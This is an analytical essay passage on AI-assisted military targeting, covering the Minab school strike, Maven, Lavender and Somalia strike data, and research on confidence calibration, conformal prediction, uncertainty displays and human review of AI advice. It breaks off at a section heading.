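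Death tolls range from just over 150 to more than 170. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to DeCamp, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final count of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. This count is the easiest to check because it lists who died. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* gives the authorities' early figure of more than 165. Iranian state media outlet PressTV still gave 168 in July, in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The Russian site 72news.ru gives more than 170 in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), where it summarizes an article in The Atlantic.

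Officials said the Pentagon's investigation, which began in March, had been nearly complete for several months. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru.

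A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declares the report complete, and in October it was still calling the investigation "ongoing."

### An error that software might have caught

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for the strike. The military chooses fixed sites like the Minab compound from lists that analysts have built over decades, and the compound's entry was wrong before anyone put it into Maven. A person watching thousands of sites can easily overlook a new wall. Software could compare old and new images of every site, or search the internet for each site's name.

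The military already had software for comparing images, but reviewers would normally have requested a comparison only after noticing something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. On this account, the military automated strike planning and left too much of the checking to people.

Albergotti's article appeared in March, before Bloomberg reported on the 2019 note. The note complicates the article's argument because at least one person had noticed the changes. The military had no reliable way to get that observation to the people choosing targets, and software that read only the target database would also have missed the note.

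Military experts told Albergotti that the strike would almost certainly not have happened if somebody had corrected the entry, because a site identified as a school would have come off the list. The wrong entry is therefore the clearest cause. But any list of this size will contain some errors. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data were 10 or 20 years old. If only one entry in a hundred were wrong, a day with 1,000 targets would include ten wrong ones. The other two explanations concern why nobody caught this error.

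### Trust in Maven to flag old data

Officials involved in the investigation said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't cover.

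If staff expected a warning that Maven wasn't built to give, they would have taken the lack of one as reassurance. Suppose two entries in 100 are out of date. If a program flags 80 per cent of the outdated entries and 5 per cent of the current ones, only about one unflagged entry in 230 is out of date, so the lack of a warning is useful evidence. If the program doesn't check for age at all, two unflagged entries in 100 are still out of date, and an officer who sees no warnings on her map can't tell which kind of program she has.

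This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission. It is also compatible with Palantir's denial, since a program can work as its contract requires while its users misunderstand what it does.

If Centcom staff had understood Maven's limits, someone might have compared recent images of the site with older ones. But the deadline would have been the same, so even staff who knew that Maven didn't check for old data might not have had time to do it themselves. The officials also haven't said that the staff who misunderstood Maven were the ones who handled the Minab site. The misunderstanding is therefore a plausible explanation, but a less certain one than the database error.

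After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that more automation could have helped, although it doesn't prove that the feature would have flagged the school. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning when the intelligence is flawed, but how much the absence of a warning should reassure them depends on how many outdated entries the feature misses. No figures for that appear to be public.

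### Speed and staff cuts

The third explanation is that political leaders are mostly to blame, because they demanded a huge opening attack after cutting the staff who might have questioned its targets. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Reviews by these teams were not mandatory, but they had become routine after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

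The cuts could have made review much slower. If a first look at a site takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites take about 167 hours, which is about two working days for ten people or four weeks for one. But the officials said the lack of review was also a deliberate choice, since commanders did not involve the team in planning. Restoring the staff would have made no difference unless commanders also involved them.

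If the team had looked at the site, its usual mapping of civilians near a target could well have led it to the playground. The officials, however, said it was unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the site. That depends largely on whether the team would have used recent images or the old ones.

More time alone might not have saved the school either. The entry stayed wrong for more than six years after the analyst's note, through several reviews and without any deadline. Some of the staffing problems also predate Hegseth. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the Maven Smart System, described targeting as a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

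Officials attributed the strike to many smaller failures, and the explanations are compatible. If image comparison, target vetting and a civilian-harm review each had a 50% chance of exposing the error, and the checks were independent, all three would have missed it one time in eight. But the checks may not have been independent, because three teams that all used the same old images could easily have made the same mistake.

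### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system makes uncertain judgements about people, whereas the error at Minab began with outdated information about a building. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

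According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of the marked names by hand about two weeks into the war. It found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas and approved the system for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If nine in ten of those 3,700 were men, checking that each target was male would catch only one in ten of the errors. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take one officer about 206 hours, and checking each for half an hour would take about 11 working years.

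The 90 per cent figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the army took the sample. Officers told Abraham that superiors pressed them for more targets, and that on days when they had too few, they attacked at a lower threshold. As with the "confirmed" addresses, a lower threshold would bring in a larger share of wrong names, and the original sample would not show that increase.

The definition of a correct identification was itself uncertain. One source said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender on data that included civil defence workers. A manual check that used the same loose definition would count a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. Even a correct score could lead to the wrong man being targeted if a militant had given his phone to a relative.

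The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute over what the analysts did is more important than the one over what the system is for. The army could help settle it by publishing how many names its analysts examined and how many they rejected.

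The Washington Post gave a different account of the review in December 2024. Two of its sources said the rules had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and that the army lowered this to one at the start of the war. If officers followed even the looser rule, they needed more than a score and a man's voice, and the 20 seconds might have been only a final check after someone else had found the corroboration. But the Post also reported that some poorly trained soldiers had attacked without corroborating the predictions.

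Both accounts could be accurate for different units or weeks. They rely on unnamed sources, and neither provides records showing how common each practice was. The experiments in which Israeli personnel showed no automation bias cannot settle the question either, because they did not reproduce a superior's demand for more names.

### Somalia after Maven

Single cases can't show whether such systems increase or reduce civilian deaths overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017. The military introduced Project Maven's software there that month to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

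Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives these figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

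Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians changed by six percentage points, which could be chance, because with so few strikes the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

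The military also changed its rules at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule that required near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without new software.

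The designation came about nine months before Maven, so part of the "before" period already had the looser rules. A better comparison would compare those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived, since the designation was in force during both. But it would cover fewer strikes and still wouldn't show which ones used Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses that, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

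The casualty data have limits too. Airwars counts alleged US strikes, but New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other forces may have carried out some of them. The military's counts are not a good substitute. The Intercept (2019) reported that a document and a former commander's remarks suggested the military may have been classing all military-age men killed in its strikes as combatants.

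The analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths. Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is easier to defend, but the same data can't rule out that it did. Without Maven, strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more people on average. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but supporting that claim would require the same strike-by-strike records.

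Bot Mutiny, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven's first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of footage from there.

Accurate detection can also lead to a wrong attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed his friends, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was no evidence that the men inside were fighters.

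Centcom's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

### More strikes at the same error rate

If most of the additional deaths in Somalia came from additional strikes, the accuracy of each strike explains only part of the increase. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers who tested Israeli personnel, argues that military AI can increase harm through scale even when reviewers do not defer to it.

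At 50 targets a day, the software in his example produces 18,250 a year, compared with 100 from the human process. Suppose reviewers are equally sceptical of both and wrongly approve two targets in every 100. The human process then leads to two wrong strikes a year and the software to 365. If better software cut the error rate to two in 1,000, it would still lead to about 37 wrong strikes a year. To keep the number at two, the error rate would have to fall to less than a hundredth of its original level.

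Strikes on correctly identified targets also kill civilians. A commander may lawfully attack a military target while expecting some civilian deaths, provided they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. If software finds ten times as many such targets, each attack can pass that test while total civilian deaths rise tenfold.

The argument that scale increases harm depends on commanders striking the additional targets. They may instead run out of missiles, or use the longer list to choose targets farther from civilians. Faster strikes might also shorten a war or replace less accurate shelling, so more strikes could mean fewer deaths overall.

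They used it in Iran for a very fast campaign. According to Newswav, Airwars found that the United States and Israel said they had hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition against Islamic State had hit in its first six months. 72news.ru writes that the Pentagon reported 13,000 targets in the first weeks. If one in 1,000 of those had been an outdated entry like the one for Minab, the list would have included 13 outdated entries.

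Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though a single crash can turn the public against them. The comparison works if the number of strikes stays the same, but he acknowledges that it may not, because autonomy makes more strikes possible. A safer car reduces expected deaths on the same journey, but a targeting program can also lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have had time to plan.

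## What a system should show about its own uncertainty

According to officials, some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, although nobody had built it to do so. An on-screen list of the checks Maven had run might have corrected that belief. Many systems instead show a confidence figure next to each answer, and researchers have tested how people use it.

### Displayed confidence

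In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions and made half of them wrong.

In eight puzzles the confidence label was a good guide, because correct suggestions were marked high confidence and wrong ones low. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers. In the seven puzzles where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Both gains appear with a per cent sign in the study's abstract, but they are percentage-point differences. In an earlier pilot, people working alone solved about 26 per cent of the puzzles. A gain of 20 points would raise that to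 46 per cent, while a 20 per cent increase would raise it to only about 31.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of puzzles calibrated and the second miscalibrated. In the usual sense, a calibrated system is still wrong in one out of ten cases that it scores 0.9, but they would count each of those cases as miscalibrated. A well-calibrated system would produce both kinds of case, so its benefit would probably fall between 2 and 20 points. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty or practice may explain part of the gap, because the two groups contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

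Logic puzzles resemble an analyst's work in that people have to decide how far to trust advice they can't easily verify. But a puzzle has a single right answer and needs no outside information, whereas an analyst can look for another record or phone a colleague. The participants also did barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to rely on the label. Someone who knows the neighbourhood around Mill Lane might rely on it less.

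The 2024 study *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* comes closer to testing calibration in the usual sense, because it gave different groups differently calibrated systems. Participants relied on wrong advice 41 per cent of the time when the AI was overconfident, compared with 28 per cent when it was well calibrated. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. An agency therefore can't count on staff to discount inflated scores on their own.

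Users also weigh a displayed figure against their own confidence. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Those least sure of their first answer switched to the AI's 82 per cent of the time, and those most sure switched 36 per cent of the time. This is sensible if people are surest when they are right, but overconfident analysts are often sure when they are wrong.

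Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which deliberately overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, because people read probabilities badly. An agency would have trouble using this finding. Setting a decision threshold by how harmful each kind of error is requires a probability that hasn't been exaggerated, and an exaggeration that helps an overly cautious reader would mislead a less cautious one.

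### Recalibration

If a system's scores are too high, developers can often correct them without retraining it. Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues tested, works as follows:

1. The developers set aside a batch of cases with known answers that the network did not train on.
2. They run the network on the batch and record its raw output *z* for each possible answer.
3. They turn the raw outputs into probabilities, dividing each by a number *T*, the temperature:

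   *p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

4. They look for the value of *T* that makes the average penalty, −log *p* for the correct answer, as small as possible.
5. They keep that *T* for all later cases.

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one pulls the probabilities closer together. For a yes-or-no question, the method raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. With a temperature of 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.75, and a score of 0.5 does not change.

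The network's top answer also stays the same, because scaling doesn't change the order of the raw outputs. Recalibration therefore corrects the displayed figure without making the system any better at telling true claims from false ones. Conversely, badly calibrated scores can still separate the two. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial AI scores that were too high, too low or reversed, in which an ideal observer could still have told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones 97 per cent of the time.

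A system's average confidence can also match its accuracy while its individual scores are unreliable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applied temperature scaling to 554 moves by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a puzzle that it solved with a partner. Afterwards, the model's average confidence was 53.1 per cent and it was right 53.4 per cent of the time. These averages matched because scores that were too high for some moves offset scores that were too low for others, and the expected calibration error was still 0.157. A randomly chosen correct move had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 62 per cent of the time. The Brier score was 0.271, which is worse than the 0.249 that would have resulted from giving every move a score of 53 per cent.

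A correction that fits one set of cases can fail on another. Suppose developers choose a temperature in the city where half of all candidate addresses are current, and the agency then uses the software in the city where only one in five is. An address that should get a probability of 0.5 in the first city should get 0.2 in the second on the same evidence. No temperature can make that change, because 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever *T* is. If the developers know the new base rate, they can correct the odds with Bayes' rule. If the records have got worse, say because the clinic has stopped asking patients about moves, they need a new batch of checked addresses.

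The batch has to be fairly large. If staff check 100 addresses with scores near 0.7 and find 70 current, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 400 addresses, it is about 4.5. A screen that shows a score could also show when and where the agency last made this comparison, so an officer in a new city would know that nobody had tested the score there.

### Letting the system give no answer

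A system can also *abstain*, or return no answer, when its confidence is below a set level. This reduces the share of its answers that are wrong but also reduces *coverage*, the share of cases that get an answer.

Suppose calibrated software looks for the current addresses of 1,000 people and scores the best candidate address for each person. The score is 0.95 for 200 people, 0.8 for 300, 0.6 for another 300 and 0.4 for the last 200.

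| Lowest score that gets an answer | People with an answer | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 310 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 190 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The table leaves out what happens to the people without an answer. If the agency sets the level at 0.8, its staff have to find the other 500 themselves, and these are the hard cases. The software would have been right about 260 of them, or 52 per cent. If the staff find 70 per cent, total errors fall from 310 to 220. If they are so busy that they guess, and find only 45 per cent, total errors rise to 345.

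Abstention also requires that wrong answers mostly have low scores, and many wrong answers in the tests on cloudy satellite images did not. The GPT-4.1 scores would have been a poor guide to which moves to hold back, because they barely separated right moves from wrong ones.

The wording of a non-answer matters too. If the software leaves a blank on the map when it abstains, an officer may conclude that it searched and found nothing. She would also act differently on "not enough evidence" than on "no address on file."

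### Conformal prediction

With *conformal prediction*, a system returns a set of possible answers instead of giving a single answer or abstaining. The set is larger when the system is less sure, and the method guarantees how often, on average, it will contain the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which needs only a trained model and a batch of labelled cases.

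Suppose a program labels vehicles in drone images as lorries, buses or ambulances, and its developers want it to give a set of possible labels that includes the right one at least 80 per cent of the time.

1. They hold out nine images whose labels they know. The program gave the correct labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.10.
2. They compute an error score for each image by subtracting that probability from 1. The scores run from 0.05 for the first image to 0.60 for the eighth and 0.90 for the ninth.
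3. They multiply 0.8 by the number of images plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth smallest error score, 0.60, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the program returns every label with an error score of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.40.

If the program gives a new image 0.48 for a lorry, 0.42 for a bus and 0.10 for an ambulance, the set is "lorry or bus". If it gives a clear picture 0.85 for a lorry, the set is just "lorry". If the three scores are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, the set is empty, which an officer could misread as an empty road.

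If the new image is the same kind of image as the nine, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the program is, although a poor one will return sets too long to be useful.

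The 80 per cent is an average over many batches of held-out images as well as over many new images. With a batch of nine, the true rate for the resulting threshold typically differs from 80 per cent by about 12 percentage points, compared with about one point for a batch of 999. To guarantee 95 per cent, the developers need at least 19 held-out images, because with fewer the method can guarantee that rate only by returning every label every time.

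The average can also hide a group for which the sets usually miss the truth. Suppose a program with a 90 per cent guarantee examines 900 daytime images and 100 night images. If its sets contain the truth for 95 per cent of the daytime images and 45 per cent of the night ones, they are correct for 855 plus 45 images, or 900 out of 1,000. The guarantee holds even though more than half of the night sets are wrong. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes describe the guarantee as if it covered the individual case, which no method can promise without further assumptions about the data. Developers can set a separate threshold for night images if they have enough labelled ones.

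If the army then starts flying half its missions at night, the overall rate falls to 70 per cent, even though the program does no worse than before on either kind of image. The guarantee no longer applies because it depends on new cases being like the held-out ones. Some newer versions adjust the threshold after each miss, but they work only if somebody soon learns the right answer, and an agency rarely learns it for an address it never visits.

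A set also doesn't show how likely each member is. An officer who reads "lorry or ambulance" can't tell whether an attack passes her threshold, because the chance that the vehicle is an ambulance could be 5 per cent or 50. The set suits an officer who wants to guard against the worst case, because she could refuse to attack whenever it includes "ambulance".

Experiments on people have had mixed results. A randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer equally often. That suggests the varying length is useful, perhaps because people can tell from a long list that a case is hard. But *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that on easy images people did no better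 with the sets than with the program's top answer or its top few, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the set was small, even though their stated rate of containing the correct answer isn't guaranteed for such images.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposes making experts choose from the set, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the system. In simulations this could make them more accurate. But if the set contains the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, experts who must choose from it will be wrong at least 10 per cent of the time. An officer deciding on a raid or an air strike would need a way to answer "none of these".

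### Dates, origins and contrary evidence

All these methods produce a better number or a better list, but a reader who sees only the result still can't check it. For Mill Lane, a few more lines would have told the analyst most of what she needed:

| Item | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 70 per cent likely to be current, based on 400 addresses that staff checked in this city in June |
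| Latest observation | He told a clinic receptionist in March that he lived there |
| Sources | Three databases list the address, and all three copied it from the clinic |
| Evidence against | None found, but nobody has asked the landlord or the neighbours |

The date lets her judge how far the evidence has decayed. If 4 per cent of such tenants move each month, an address that was correct in March has a 78 per cent chance of being correct in September, and a two-year-old address has a 38 per cent chance. The date has to be when the observation was made. If a data broker copied the clinic's entry in August, they might stamp it "August", and the record would look five months fresher than it is. At Minab, staff had reviewed the school's entry several times, so the date of the last review would have been falsely reassuring. The date of the last image compared with the entry would have been more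 useful.

The line on sources prevents double counting only if each database passes on a record's origin along with the record. Many won't have done so. When the origin is missing, the screen should show it as unknown, and the software should treat the record as a possible copy until somebody traces it.

Contrary evidence is harder to supply because the software has to search for it. At Minab, a search of only the target database would have found nothing against the entry, because the analyst's note was in another tool. The last line of the table therefore lists who hasn't been asked as well as what was found. Palantir's later checking feature could likewise list the sources it covers.

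If the software found a pattern by searching, the reader also needs to know how many patterns it tried. The burglary tool that linked break-ins to home football matches could print "best of 6,000 comparisons, about six of which would pass this test by chance" under the graph.

*Traceable Uncertainty for Threat Evaluation in Air to Ground Scenarios* (Steinhauer and Karlsson, 2013) presents a method for tracing uncertainty through each step of a threat assessment and identifying the situations in which a person should step in. This would suit the border agency whose four teams each left out a doubt, because the last team could see which of the four links was weakest. However, the method is for software, and people may not use what it shows them.

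More lines on a screen also take longer to read. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, describes a target identification task in which people did worse when a symbol for the degree of uncertainty came with a written note on confidence than when they saw the symbol alone. The reviewers suspected information overload. But hiding the details until the user asks for them may also hurt understanding. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested a military map on which a program identified targets. Users understood the situation better when the probabilities were always visible as labels than when they had to move a cursor over a dot to see them, which some of them presumably didn't do. The study had few users and only two designs, so an agency would do better to test both on its own staff.

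### Tests on officers and soldiers

Experiments with military and other expert users are small, and they don't show that displaying uncertainty reliably improves decisions.

The most favourable result comes from a study of submarine officers. A crew that only listens for other vessels learns the direction of a sound but not how far away its source is, so the officer in charge must decide when an estimate of the position is good enough to fire a torpedo. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, had 15 US submarine officers do this in a simulator with two displays. One listed the possible positions in a table, and the other drew them on a map and in plots. The officers' probability of hitting the target was 0.80 with the drawings and 0.62 with the table. The gain was almost entirely among the eight officers who did not teach this skill for a living. With the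 drawings, their probability of a hit was 0.75, close to the instructors' 0.84.

With so few attempts, a gap of 18 points could easily be chance, although the paper reports it as statistically significant. The paper's counts are also puzzling, because it lists 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37, when 15 officers with one scenario on each display should have produced 30 results. The drawings also contained somewhat more information than the table. The experiment compared two ways of showing uncertainty and didn't test a display without it, because submariners had worked with uncertainty displays for decades and would have found a screen that showed no uncertainty absurd.

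In the air defence study *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators identified aircraft from imperfect sensor data, and half of them saw how accurate the data were. Those who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, but they labelled more aircraft hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. The two groups did not differ significantly in threats caught, false alarms or confidence. The researchers suggest that experts prepare for the worst when data are visibly uncertain and safety is at stake. That is reasonable if a missed attacker could sink a ship, but it could endanger an airliner near a busy civilian airport.

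*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes a virtual reality experiment with 36 active-duty soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds the soldier saw only a box around the figure. In others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed a program's changing estimate of the chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

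The displays made little difference to the overall error rate, but they seem to have changed the kind of error. Soldiers with only the box were careful about calling anyone an enemy. When they called a distant figure in unmixed camouflage an enemy, they were wrong 18 per cent of the time. With the dots they were wrong 33 per cent of the time, about as often as when they called such a figure a friend. The uncertainty ranges for these two percentages overlap a good deal, so the size of the change is doubtful. The direction is still worrying, because soldiers appeared to rely on the program most when the figure was far away, where its estimate was least accurate.

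In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, people chose places to land a helicopter in the mountains, and neither time pressure nor showing uncertainty on the map affected their accuracy. Taken together, the results suggest that people react to displayed uncertainty, often by leaning towards one kind of error. An agency should therefore count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately before it adopts a display. Asking staff which design they prefer is not enough, because the Australian review found that satisfaction with a display does not always go with better awareness of the situation.

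### When explanations help

A system can also explain its answer, for example by listing the facts that raised or lowered a score. Fregosi and colleagues cite research in which explanations persuaded people that wrong advice was right, and other work in which a poor explanation led people to reject correct advice.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people. Each participant judged whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than 15,000 dollars, then saw a program's answer and could change their own. The program was normally 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until half of its answers were wrong. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the program's answer. On average, each participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about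 once and from a wrong answer to a correct one about 0.6 times, so the advice made their judgements slightly less accurate overall.

In a survey afterwards, participants rated how clear the program's reasoning had seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to following wrong advice. A negative figure means that people who found the reasoning clearer followed less of it:

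| Link from clearer reasoning to following wrong advice | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the program's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the program more of the responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, understanding the program helps people resist its mistakes, but it also makes them trust it more and feel less responsible, and these two effects together outweigh the benefit. People who found the reasoning clear also accepted more correct advice (+0.174), so they may have been more willing to switch whether the advice was right or wrong.

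The experiment gives weaker evidence about explanations themselves. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they couldn't assign how clear or competent the program seemed, and a trusting person might rate both highly and also follow more advice. Seeing explanations raised perceived clarity only modestly. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues have therefore found a plausible way for explanations to backfire, but they haven't shown that theirs did. They also tested only one type of explanation, on a low-stakes task.

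An explanation should be most useful when it gives the reader something she can check with less effort than redoing the work. If software values a car at 20,000 dollars mainly because of its low mileage, a buyer can look at the odometer. "Clinic record: 40 per cent of the score" is much less useful to an analyst, because it describes the software's arithmetic and doesn't help her find out whether the man has moved. If the software gave the name of the clinic and the date of his visit, she could call the clinic to check.

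*Black Box Warfare* found that people approved an AI's advice as often as a human's when they had fuller information. An explanation can have the same effect without helping people check whether the advice is right. For example, an accurate explanation of why the Minab school was on the target list might have read "classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility". A planner could have checked that classification only if the screen had also shown the old image it was based on and a recent image of the same site.

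## Keeping human review independent and calibrated

Even if Maven had shown planners a recent image of the Minab school, someone would still have needed the time and willingness to look at it. Agencies usually respond to worries about software by having a person review its output before anyone acts on it. That improves decisions only if the reviewer can add something the software lacks.

### Does adding a person help?

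*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

A follow-up by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Both reviews report differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. With a *g* of 0.5, the average performer in the better group beats about 69 per cent of the other group.

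| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice therefore helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last figure in the table comes from only 171 of the later review's 1,955 results, because few of its studies tested the AI by itself. For that review, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

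Results varied widely between experiments. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone (+0.46) when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone (−0.54) when the AI was better. One research team tested both situations with the same set-up. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time when identifying birds, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, an agency that buys software because it outperforms its staff can't expect the same staff to correct it well.

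These results don't yet justify removing the reviewer. In the hotel and bird tasks, the person and the AI judged the same text or picture, whereas an analyst can gather information the program lacks, for example by phoning a landlord. The averages also don't reflect how harmful each kind of error is, and a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy may be worth having if she prevents wrongful arrests. In addition, researchers decide whether the person or the AI is the better partner after seeing the results, which makes that partner look slightly better than it is. Still, the reviews don't support the common assumption that a person and a program together must be safer than either alone.

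### Green's case against required oversight

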